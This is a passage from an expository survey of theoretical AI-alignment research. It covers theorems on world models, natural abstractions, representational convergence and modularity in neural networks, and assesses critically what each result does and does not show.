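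Nayebi derives several corollaries from it, including one about modularity and one about different agents arriving at equivalent memories. Another concerns agents whose circumstances change in ways they can't directly see. For example, the bridge may usually be blocked on market days and usually clear on other days. If this flips the correct bet about the bridge, a robot with low regret must distinguish market days from other days in its memory. Nayebi compares such variables to moods, which influence perception and choice across many activities, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The proof doesn't fully support the comparison to moods, because it only requires the memory to differ where the difference flips a bet, and this could happen separately for each kind of bet. It doesn't require one lasting variable that influences everything the robot does.

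The same caution applies to "memory" in general. In the theorem, an agent's memory is whatever information about its past its choices depend on. This could be a set of predictions, a complete recording of the past, or a lookup table from histories to bets. Because the theorem is about information inside the agent, it shows more than that the agent acts as if it had a model, but it does not show that the agent has a separate model.

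### Random agents and invisible states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) takes a different approach to some of the same questions. It allows the agent to randomize but, like the original theorem, requires it to do well on every goal up to a given depth. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two branches of an either-or goal always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success, and nothing can be learned from its choices. Allowing randomness also weakens the guarantee: for a transition probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

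Oddly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, whatever the agent can observe. After the opening choice, the agent can achieve the best possible chance of success by moving at random, since there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the right state often enough. It may even reach its goal without knowing it. The agent only has to get the opening choice right, and for that its policy must reflect the true probability.

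The agent couldn't have learned the probability from its own observations. The information would have to come from a training or selection process that depends on outcomes the agent does not observe. Evolution can work this way, since it rewards an animal for the food it actually eats, not for what it perceives. But if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, the result no longer holds. Cifuentes notes that when all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing any of the transition probabilities, and leaves open what one could recover in less extreme cases.

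Cifuentes also greatly simplified the goals. The goal "cross exactly 25 times in 50 attempts" is formally a choice among more than 100 trillion sequences of successes and failures. The simpler goals offer a choice between only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the true probability of crossing is 0.3. One success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). An observer who sees the robot switch from choosing the failures to choosing the success when the run of failures grows from three to four can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow the range further, and for a deterministic agent the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original bound.

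### How much an ordinary goal reveals

All the agents so far have to handle a large family of specially constructed goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much we learn about an environment from an agent that is optimal for just one goal, the usual one of collecting as much reward as possible over time. If the environment has n states and the agent has m actions in each, a deterministic optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

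The proof is a symmetry argument. A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. Suppose two policies differ only at the station, where one turns left and the other turns right. For every town in which the first is optimal, the second is optimal in the town where the effects of turning left and right at the station are swapped. If we initially consider all transition probabilities equally likely, each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of possible towns. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits.

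The result holds for any reward that varies with the state, whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward or long-run average reward. It assumes that our initial beliefs about the environment treat the actions alike. If we already knew that turning left at the station is the best choice in most towns, we would learn less from an optimal agent that turns left.

In an environment the size of the one in the extraction experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information. A complete description of such an environment requires 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy gives about a fortieth of a bit for each. That is enough to rule out most possible environments but far too little to identify the right one.

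Writing down the policy also takes exactly 46 bits. A list of one action for each state contains all 46 bits, with no map or predictions. Harwood and colleagues describe the quantity as a lower bound on an "implicit world model" and make no claim about what form such a model takes. So for a single goal, even the model that can be recovered is only partial.

### Do the tasks already require predictions?

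Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the original theorem are unnatural, and that being able to achieve them amounts to modeling the individual transition probabilities. If so, the theorem may be close to circular. An agent that can tell whether it will cross the bridge more than 25 times in 50 attempts already knows roughly how likely it is to cross.

Much of this is right. In the either-or goals, all the skill lies in the robot's opening turn, which is a prediction. After that, the robot keeps returning to the bridge and trying again, whichever result it is aiming for. Cifuentes makes the same observation about agents that can't see the state, and Nayebi's bets under partial observation are explicitly predictions. Nayebi argues that adding the report doesn't make the result less general, because any agent could privately commit to one of two incompatible plans before it acts.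 That shows that the report doesn't change the environment, but not that the tasks agents are trained on contain choices of this kind.

One defense of the theorems is that ordinary tasks often depend on probabilities. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the repair is difficult, it should look for the engineer, and if engineers are hard to find, it should try the repair. A robot that reliably chooses well must be sensitive to both the chance that its repair will succeed and the chance of finding an engineer. They also note that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals up to a given depth, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would work equally well.

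But a single choice of this kind only lets us compare two probabilities. If the robot starts the repair, we learn that the repair was at least nearly as likely to succeed as the search for an engineer. To estimate the repair's actual chance of success, we would need to see the robot choose between the repair and a series of alternatives with different, known chances of success. An instruction-following agent that could handle any goal up to depth 101 would face such a series among its goals, but a robot trained to fix machines in one factory might never face one.

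The circularity charge is also stronger against some parts of these results than others. It is hardly surprising that good predictions require information. It is less obvious how much information a given amount of regret implies, or that goals for the next step alone reveal no transition probabilities, however well the agent does. The theorems are best read as conversions from measurable performance on a stated set of tasks to measurable accuracy about a stated set of events.

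There is reason to expect a system to contain a recoverable world model if its training rewarded many decisions that depended on how likely something was, at many different odds. A robot that only ever had to choose between a bridge and a tunnel could always choose correctly with no information beyond which one is better.

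## Theorems about shared abstractions

Two delivery robots could predict the town's traffic equally well using different concepts. One might track bridges, rain and market days, while the other stores thousands of numbers that match nothing people have words for. The theorems about world models apply equally to both, because they concern how accurate an agent's information is, not which concepts it uses.

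Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners in the same world arrive at roughly the same summaries of it. If he is right, researchers can expect to find familiar concepts inside trained networks, and they have a better chance of describing goals in terms that an AI system will interpret as intended.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

In his interview with Filan, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into parts, which amount to these claims:

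- Little of the information in one part of the world reaches distant parts.
- Different learners find the same summaries of the world.
- Human concepts are mostly among those summaries.

Only the claim about different learners is a selection claim. The claim about distance concerns physics and could be true in a world with no learners. The claim about human concepts compares one known learner with the rest. In his third post of 2021, Wentworth wrote that he expected future theorems to show the selection claim, namely that agents evolve to reason with natural abstractions under a fairly broad range of conditions.

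When Filan asked which agents this covers, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address the question. By 2023 his best guess was that it covers distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. That would include brains and neural networks, which have many interacting parts and develop by small changes, but perhaps not a program found by checking every possible program.

He believes in shared summaries partly because children learn words so quickly. A black-and-white picture made of a million dots can take 2^1,000,000 forms. A child who considered every possible rule for sorting these into apples and non-apples would need someone to label each picture. Real children need only one or two examples, so they must already expect words to refer to certain kinds of thing. This is good evidence that humans share such expectations, but weaker evidence that machines do, since humans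 also share a brain design.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, an early result about distance, is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. If the message is a yes or a no and each player mishears it a tenth of the time, the answer is right with probability 0.55 after ten players and 0.51 after twenty, hardly better than a guess.

If each player hears only the previous one, the amount of information about the original message can only fall or stay level as it passes down the chain. Since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off, and from then on each player passes on essentially everything that is left. Information therefore survives a very long chain only if the later links transmit it almost perfectly, a result called the *Telephone Theorem*.

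In the physical version, the players are replaced by nested shells around a spinning gear. Whatever is inside a shell can affect the outside only through the shell. Information about a single atom's motion is soon lost in noise, but information about the gear's speed of rotation travels much further.

The information that gets through may depend on the direction. Filan imagined a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, that broadcasts the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that different chains of shells would then give different abstractions, each for its own region of space.

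### Natural latents

The current version of the theory doesn't need chains or distances. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a *latent variable* Λ, which a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain them. Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
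- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is at most a small number of bits.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a typical example. A thermometer in either half gives the same reading, and for someone who knows the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one half reveal almost nothing about those in the other. Each part has to contain many molecules, since a single molecule has no temperature.

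A coin example shows how closely the conditions can hold. Suppose every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information because, for example, 900 heads in the first batch makes about 900 likely in the second. The table compares four possible summaries.

| Summary | Information the batches still share, given the summary | Uncertainty about the summary after seeing one batch |
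|---|---|---|
| The coin's exact bias | None | Unlimited, since a batch shows the bias only to within about 3 percentage points |
| The bias, rounded down to a tenth | About 1 bit | About 0.3 bits |
| Which side won the first batch | About 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits, from the second batch |
| The full record of the first batch | None | About 720 bits, from the second batch |

Wentworth and Lorell calculated the figure of 0.058 bits. The figure is small because the second batch leaves real doubt about which side won the first only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and the probability of that is about 0.06.

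No summary in the table satisfies both conditions well. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover, but the discarded digits still link the batches. The bias is therefore only roughly a natural latent. Some pairs of variables have no useful natural latent, because an exact one must be fully recoverable from each variable alone and account for all of the dependence between them.

### When one learner's summary contains another's

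Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same coin. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both divide their observations into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and use a latent variable that satisfies mediation, though not necessarily the same one. Their main theorem is that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

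A natural latent is sufficient because Bob's variable must carry all the information the two parts share. Each part alone reveals Alice's variable, so hers consists of shared information, and Bob's must contain it. A natural latent is also necessary. Bob could use the full record of the first batch as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is a function of that record, the first batch alone determines it. Bob could equally have used the second batch, so that batch alone must also determine Alice's variable, which is the redundancy condition.

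The version dated September 5, 2025 also covers approximate cases. Given Bob's variable, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most his mediation error plus twice her redundancy error. If Bob's variable is the exact bias and Alice's is which side won the first batch, that uncertainty is at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

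### Why this is not yet a selection theorem

The theorem doesn't compare how well different learners perform, so it gives no reason for selection to favor those that use natural latents. Bob is free to store the full record of the first batch. Alice's summary can be computed from that record, but no distinct part of Bob's memory has to represent it.

Wentworth told Filan that optimal performance alone can't close this gap. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave perfectly while everything in between looked like noise. He expected the additional structure to come from the breadth and robustness of the solutions that selection finds.

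Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can carry only limited information from one place to another should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must not depend on any single input should tend to track it. For example, a robot with little memory might remember that it rained but not where each puddle was. A robot with unreliable cameras might also track the rain, since any one of the cameras can detect it.

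Turning these reasons into a theorem would require showing that surplus or fragile information lowers performance and that training responds to the difference. Real networks often have capacity to spare. Filan pointed out that they can memorize random images with random labels, though this takes longer than learning from real data. The extra time suggests that training somewhat favors regularities, but it doesn't show that those regularities are natural latents.

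### Nayebi's convergence result

Nayebi does start from performance. The agents make yes-or-no bets about what they will observe, as in the theorems about memory. Each history has a list of correct answers to all the tests, with "unclear" wherever the probability is too close to one half. If two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, and neither agent's memory distinguishes histories that have the same list, then their memories are the same up to relabeling. Each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, at least for the histories the evaluation covers.

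The result also depends on the condition that memory contains no surplus distinctions, which Nayebi calls *minimality*. Suppose three robots are tested only on whether a bridge is open. The first remembers only whether the bridge is probably open or probably closed. The second remembers this and the weather, and the third remembers this and the day of the week. All three can have zero regret. The first robot's memory can be worked out from either of the others, but the second and third robots' memories can't be worked out from each other, because the weather and the day of the week don't determine each other.

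Low regret therefore shows only that each robot's memory keeps the distinctions it needs. Remembering more doesn't increase a robot's regret, so the memories match only because the corollary excludes robots that do so. Bob's full record of the first batch creates the same kind of problem for the theorem about natural latents.

Minimality also rules out some useful distinctions. If the threshold for a clear answer is 80 percent, the memory must not distinguish a bridge that is 85 percent likely to be open from one that is 99 percent likely, unless another test separates the two cases. An agent betting at varied odds would need that distinction. Minimality can conflict with low regret. If the bridge is 55 percent likely to be open after one history and 45 percent likely after another, both answers count as unclear, so the memory must merge the two histories, although the best bets differ.

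A further assumption is that whenever two histories have different lists, there is some test on which their best bets are confident and opposite. If one history makes the bridge 80 percent likely to be open and another makes it 60 percent likely, their lists differ but the best bet is the same, so another test would have to distinguish them.

### The 2023 critique

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the work on natural abstractions in 2023. They thought the subject was important for alignment, but disagreed with Wentworth about how much of the theory had been worked out.

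Their first objection was that the results describe how much information a variable contains, not how a system encodes it. For example, suppose someone scrambles a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In information theory the scrambled version is equivalent to the original, but it is useless to someone trying to read it. Wentworth agreed and said that encoding had become his main topic. The 2025 theorem still has this gap, because Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's that nobody could feasibly compute.

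They also objected that redundancy depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. If one describes the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint reveals the side. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, and that this strongly favors dividing the world into patches of space and time. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists routinely use midpoints and distances. The 2025 theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the division.

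Another problem was that the theorems described infinite limits. A gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy, so most useful abstractions would disappear at infinite distance. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and later wrote that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 error bounds are a real improvement for that case. He also conceded that he had been overexcited in claiming to have basically proved that distant parts of the world have small summaries. The Telephone Theorem shows that the surviving information is well preserved, but it doesn't show that there is little of it.

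Finally, the critics worried that there were still no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he was more interested in finding the right concepts quickly than in producing results that were easy to defend. A commenter objected that if the hypothesis is only that "most" cognitive systems converge, its supporters can treat any counterexample as an exception.

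### Do trained models agree?

Researchers outside the program have run the largest experiments on the question. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that AI models' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work, along with the success of merging separately trained networks, as evidence that shared concepts are the normal outcome.

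The standard test uses 1,024 images with matching texts from Wikipedia. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each text. For each image-text pair, researchers find the ten nearest neighbors in each model and count how many appear in both sets. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of them by chance. The overlap increases with the models' capability, even though one model has processed only images and the other only text.

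Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate such scores. Longer lists of numbers can look similar by chance, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that images and texts no longer corresponded, repeating the whole procedure many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

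Across 204 pairs of models, this greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all the items at once. For linear CKA, a common measure of this kind, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances.

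In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. So they built a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links connecting all 1,024 items, then counted the links two models shared. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also tended to rise with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968.

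They then gave shared links less credit if the two models disagreed about their length. When a 1 percent mismatch removed almost two thirds of a link's credit, the local and global scores fell to 5.8 and 5.5 percent of their original values. When it took a 10 percent mismatch to remove that much credit, the scores fell only to 39.2 and 34.9 percent. These figures would fit average mismatches of roughly 15 to 20 percent, so the two models' distances are not wildly different. But the scores rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter. The convergence that You and colleagues found is mainly in which items are related, at both small and large scales.

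Even this agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 items, two models might choose the same neighbor for a picture of a dog because there is only one other dog. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) shows examples from collections of about 1 million and 15 million items. In these examples, each model finds a better match than it did in the smaller collection, but the two models no longer choose the same one.

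Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models converge on the structure of language, not of reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models, attributes part of their similarity to shared architecture, because models with random parameters also show some similarity. The rest is concentrated in the layers that process the input and is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

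People wrote the texts and chose the pictures, so models trained on them could share human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural for every learner. A measure of neighbors also doesn't test either condition for a natural latent. Nor does it test Nayebi's corollary, which allows a relabeling that changes every neighbor. A more direct test would train different kinds of networks to predict data with a known natural latent, restrict the memory of some of them, and check whether the restriction makes the latent more likely to appear.

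## Theorems about modularity

A researcher who knows that a robot's network tracks rain and bridges still doesn't know where in the network to look. If the network has parts whose components interact mostly with each other, the researcher can search for the part that holds the town's layout, read it and perhaps replace it. No such part exists if every parameter affects everything the robot does. A system can only have a separate world model or planning process if it has parts, so Wentworth hoped to prove that selection favors modularity.

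In the third post of 2021, Wentworth called internal structure the problem that interested him most, and he drew on biology to approach it. Biologists can make bacteria follow a different chemical by swapping their receptors, and they can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. In 2022 Wentworth mentored Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin at AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers to the field carry out research projects. The three wanted to know how to measure modularity and what selects for it. McDougall's *Selection Theorems: Modularity* (2022) collects their five posts, one of which lists ten experiments for others to run.

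### What counts as a module

A modular system has parts that interact much more within themselves than with one another, but researchers disagree about what counts as interaction. Consider a tiny network that makes two decisions for the delivery robot, whether to take the bridge and whether to cover the parcels. Neurons B₁ and B₂ both copy the bridge reading, and R₁ and R₂ both copy the rain reading. The outputs are

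route = ½B₁ + ½B₂ + ½R₁ − ½R₂

cover = ½R₁ + ½R₂ + ½B₁ − ½B₂

Since R₁ always equals R₂ and B₁ always equals B₂, the last two terms in each line cancel. The route therefore depends only on the bridge, and the cover depends only on the rain.

This network's *wiring* is not modular. The usual score, Q, is the share of connection strength that lies inside the proposed modules, minus the share we would expect by chance. If we group the bridge neurons with the route and the rain neurons with the cover, half of the connection strength lies inside the groups. We would expect the same share by chance, so Q is 0, and no other grouping scores higher.

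The network is modular by *information flow*, because changing the rain reading never changes the route. It is also modular by *function*, because if we silence both rain neurons, the robot still chooses the right route but no longer covers the parcels.

The cancelling connections show why McDougall and his colleagues distrusted wiring scores, although they used one because they had nothing better. But information flow is hard to measure, because two parts can share information without exchanging any. If the bridge often closes in the rain, the bridge neurons and the rain neurons will share a lot of information even though neither group sends anything to the other. The team therefore proposed overwriting one part's activity with values chosen at random from those it often takes, and measuring how the other parts respond. In the small network, the result depends on what one overwrites. Giving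 R₁ and R₂ the same random value doesn't change the route, but overwriting only R₁ does. The team had no proof that their measure was the right one.

Functional tests have a similar weakness. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, silence each weight in turn and select those that matter most for a task. They then keep only those weights and check which tasks the network can still do. In the robot's network, silencing any one of the four connections to the route changes the output, so this method would struggle to tell the cancelling connections from the useful ones.

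### Environments that change in parts

One proposed cause of modularity is an environment whose features change one at a time. If only the temperature changes, a modular organism would only have to change the part that deals with temperature. Wentworth expected real environments to change this way if natural abstractions exist, since features such as temperature and terrain can then vary separately.

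In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small networks to look for patterns in the left and right halves of an image. They reported that modules appeared when the goal kept switching between detecting patterns in both halves and detecting a pattern in either half. In 2013 Jeff Clune and colleagues obtained modules with a fixed goal by penalizing connections. The modular networks adapted faster when the goal was later switched.

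The 2022 team first tried to define a modular change, suggesting that two goals differ modularly if there is a good network for each and the two networks differ only in the parameters of one module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the new goal means searching a tenth as many dimensions. A commenter pointed out that networks often have more parameters than they need. If a tenth of them is enough for either goal, both solutions can fit in the same tenth, so almost any two goals would count as differing modularly. The team agreed that the definition needed work.

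They then tried to replicate the 2005 experiment with neural networks and failed. Their networks weren't modular whether the goal was fixed or switching, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They had simplified how parents were chosen, and they hadn't yet tried the original paper's other experiment, on logic circuits. But an effect that is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology should still appear after small changes in the setup.

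Their best explanation was that a network switched repeatedly between the same two goals can become fine-tuned to that particular switch, and a tangled network may be better at this than a modular one. They proposed drawing goals at random, without repeats, from a large set built from the same subtasks. Another possible explanation was that their search couldn't find the modular solutions.

Even with suitable variation, the modules have to match what changes. Altenberg (2005) argued that the evolutionary advantages usually credited to modularity depend on whether the variations an organism can produce align with the directions selection favors. Modularity can make this alignment easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. A robot with one module for the north of town and another for the south gains little from that division when the speed limit changes everywhere. A selection theorem would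 therefore need a premise about where the boundaries between modules fall.

### Room to change

Wentworth's second proposed cause was that modular solutions are broad optima, which are easier for a search to find. His main argument is about the interfaces between modules. Suppose a weather module with 100 parameters passes a single number to a route module with another 100. Many changes to the weather module's parameters leave that number the same, and none of those changes affects the robot's performance.

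This shows that modular solutions have freedom, but not that they have more than other solutions. Suppose the robot trains on ten situations. If we keep the interface fixed, then in each situation the weather module must produce the right number and the route module must produce the right output. If each of these 20 requirements removes one direction of free movement, 180 of the 200 directions remain. An undivided network with 200 parameters only has to produce the ten right outputs, which leaves 190. The modular network can match this by changing its interface and compensating in the route module, but it can't have more than 190.

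Commenters raised the same objection in general terms, arguing that one can treat any network as a single large module and repeat the argument. A project member agreed that, at first sight, requiring particular behavior at two places in a network adds constraints. He suspected instead that modularity is connected to breadth because modules pass on small summaries and discard the rest.

Wentworth also argued, though he called this argument more questionable, that most mutations in a modular system affect only one module and leave the others working. This helps only if the system can tolerate losing a module. For example, a delivery robot with a broken route planner can't make deliveries, even if its weather module works well.

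Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that biological modularity might work in the opposite way, by letting a small mutation make a large but useful change, such as adding an entire body segment, which would help organisms adapt to new environments. This explanation gives no reason to expect broad optima.

### The curvature argument

Wentworth thought one version of the questionable argument could be made mathematical. Let x and y measure how far two parameters are from their best values, and let the loss of performance be

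L = ½x² + cxy + ½y²

Both curvatures are 1, and c is the strength of the interaction. At c = 0, each parameter's effect is independent of the other's. The near-optimal region, where L is less than some small ε, is an ellipse with area

area = 2πε / √(1 − c²)

At c = 0.8 the square root is 0.6, so the area is about 1.67 times what it is at c = 0. Interaction makes this peak *broader*. When x rises and y falls by the same amount, the drop from the peak is only a fifth as large as at c = 0, because the two changes partly compensate for each other. When both change in the same direction, the drop is 1.8 times as large, but this narrows the ellipse by less than the compensation lengthens it.

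The post reached the opposite conclusion because it took a large determinant of the matrix of second derivatives to mean a broad peak, when it means a steep, narrow one. The determinant here is 1 − c², which is largest when there is no interaction. A reader pointed out the problem, and Wentworth replied that he might well have made a sign error, in which case the argument was exactly wrong. The post still contains the original argument.

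A comment in the same thread suggested using the inverse of the matrix. Its diagonal entries show how far each parameter can move when the other is free to compensate. If we hold those ranges fixed instead of the curvatures, an interaction of 0.8 does shrink the area, to 0.6 times its original size. The repaired argument therefore needs a reason to compare peaks with equal ranges, and nothing about evolution or gradient descent gives one.

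A more basic problem is that whether the parameters interact depends on how we choose them. If we describe the same peak by the sum and difference of x and y, suitably scaled, it has curvatures of 1.8 and 0.2 and no interaction, but the same area. So we can't conclude from the area of a peak alone that a system has parts.

### Other measures of breadth

One could instead count flat directions, along which performance doesn't change. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* uses this kind of count for networks trained on a simple logical function. The peak above has no flat direction at c = 0 or c = 0.8, but it has one at c = 1 because only the sum of x and y matters there.

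The *local learning coefficient*, λ, gives the same ranking. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters are partly redundant. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the volume of the near-optimal region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a lower λ means a broader optimum. In simple cases λ is half the number of parameters that matter. For this peak, λ is 1 at c = 0 and c = 0.8, and ½ at c = 1. So by these two measures, the interaction either makes no difference or broadens the peak.

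The 2022 team reached a related result in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*. They treated each parameter's effect on the output, across the training data, as a feature. For a network with perfect training performance, the interaction between two parameters measures how much their features overlap. If two parameters have the same effect, raising one and lowering the other can leave the output unchanged, which produces a flat direction in the loss. A network with few independent features therefore sits in a broad basin. A commenter objected that the derivation treats the output as a single number, and that its example is contrived because the output is a weighted sum of the features.

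*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* attributes flat directions in the loss landscape to networks discarding information that distinguishes their training inputs. This fits the idea that modules pass on only summaries. But a network without modules can also discard such information, for example by dropping exact rainfall figures in its first layer, and its basin can be just as broad as a result.

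A better case for modularity concerns directions in which the loss is already flat. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) gave what they call a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to have more freedom to move in such directions. A toy example shows how interactions could reduce this freedom. Suppose x and y can each range from −1 to 1 without any loss while the other stays at 0, but changing both adds a loss of x²y². The whole square would be optimal without this interaction, but with it only about a third of the square has a loss below 0.01. The effect of an interaction on breadth therefore depends on its form, and a theorem would have to show that interactions between modules mostly reduce breadth. It would also have to connect λ to real training, since the theory's predictions apply directly only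 to a global optimum and an idealized learner.

### From neurons to parameter components

The 2022 project didn't produce a selection theorem, but it led some of its members to doubt that neurons were the right units to group into modules, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bushnaq and Griffin later helped build a method for finding better units, described in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024). The method re-expresses each layer's activity along new directions, drops those with no effect on later layers, and is designed to make the rest interact as little as possible. A standard algorithm then groups the directions into modules.

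They tested it on five small networks that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks typically use waves of several frequencies, so good modules would separate the frequencies. In the clearest of the five, with a specially adjusted setting, the modules mostly did this. Results for the other four were less clear, and they concluded that the grouping wasn't reliable. In two language models, the interactions remained fairly dense, and the new directions were no easier to interpret than those from a standard statistical method.

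The next step was to divide the parameters themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation needed for an earlier method of this kind by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces must add up to the original parameters, and as few as possible should be necessary for any given input. The others must be removable in any combination, including those an adversarial search picks to do the most damage.

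Many of the resulting pieces have recognizable functions. Those in the model's attention layers usually span several attention heads, so the functional parts don't match the units the model's designers built in. The researchers also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, a 2026 follow-up, aims to recover chosen mechanisms rather than the whole set.

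This is good evidence that a trained language model has separable functional pieces, but weaker evidence for modules in Wentworth's sense. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and those parts could still interact heavily with one another. The method also assumes this kind of modularity and searches for it, so its success doesn't explain why training would produce it.

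### Nayebi's corollary

Nayebi's corollary on "informational modularity" applies the memory theorem to tests that fall into separate blocks. If a proportion pᵢ of the tests belong to block i, the share of that block's cases in which the memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets is at most

2δ̄ / (pᵢc)

where δ̄ is the average regret over the paired histories and c is the same as before.

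Low overall regret guarantees little about a rare kind of task. Suppose 90 percent of the robot's tests concern roads and 10 percent concern whether customers are at home. With a regret of 0.03 and a margin of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the robot can make such mergers in at most 9 percent of road cases but up to 80 percent of customer cases.

The corollary doesn't require the robot to store information about the bridge and the customer separately. Suppose its memory is a single number from 0 to 3, with one value for each combination of whether the bridge is open and whether the customer is home. This memory keeps every distinction that either block requires, so the robot can have zero regret in both. Assigning the four numbers in any other order would also satisfy the corollary, as would a memory with one component for the bridge and another for the customer.

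Nayebi's discussion nevertheless presents modular decomposition as a consequence of what the tasks demand. If "modular" means that the system has separate parts, this doesn't follow.

### Putting a price on connections

Selection favors separate parts only if it penalizes something that an undivided system has more of. Experiments with trained networks support this. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular tasks learned modular solutions when their neurons had multiplicative noise, which makes stronger signals noisier, but not when the neurons had no noise or purely additive noise. A penalty that reduced the neurons' overall activity had a similar effect to multiplicative noise.

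Shi and colleagues obtained modules by penalizing the weights. They trained networks with three hidden layers on five calculations, such as a + b and ab, and scored each layer by how concentrated the influence of its important weights was on single tasks. Without a penalty, the median scores for the three layers ended at 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. A strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised the deepest layer's score to 0.88. The first layer stayed much less specialized, which is reasonable because all five tasks use the same inputs and can share the early steps.

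The form of the penalty also mattered. Penalizing the squares of the weights, which is common in practice, produced less specialized networks because it shrinks weights without forcing them to exactly zero. A theorem that assumed only some penalty on large weights would not account for this difference. These results concern small networks in which the researchers had already separated the tasks by giving each its own outputs. When a robot uses the same map for every delivery, its training has no such division.

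Specialized parts may be unable to work alone. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux, 2026) made groups of neurons compete during training. The groups specialized even when all were active together, but they came to rely on one another. Only sparse training made each group usable alone. A researcher who finds the neurons that specialize in the town's layout therefore can't assume that they would still work as a map if copied into another robot.

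## Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure?

A robot's network could divide into modules without any of them making plans. Researchers who worry about AI agents usually have in mind a system with a world model, a search process that uses the model to find plans, and a representation of the agent's goals. In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies this kind of architecture. If it does, developers could conclude that a system contains a planner just from how reliably it gets results.

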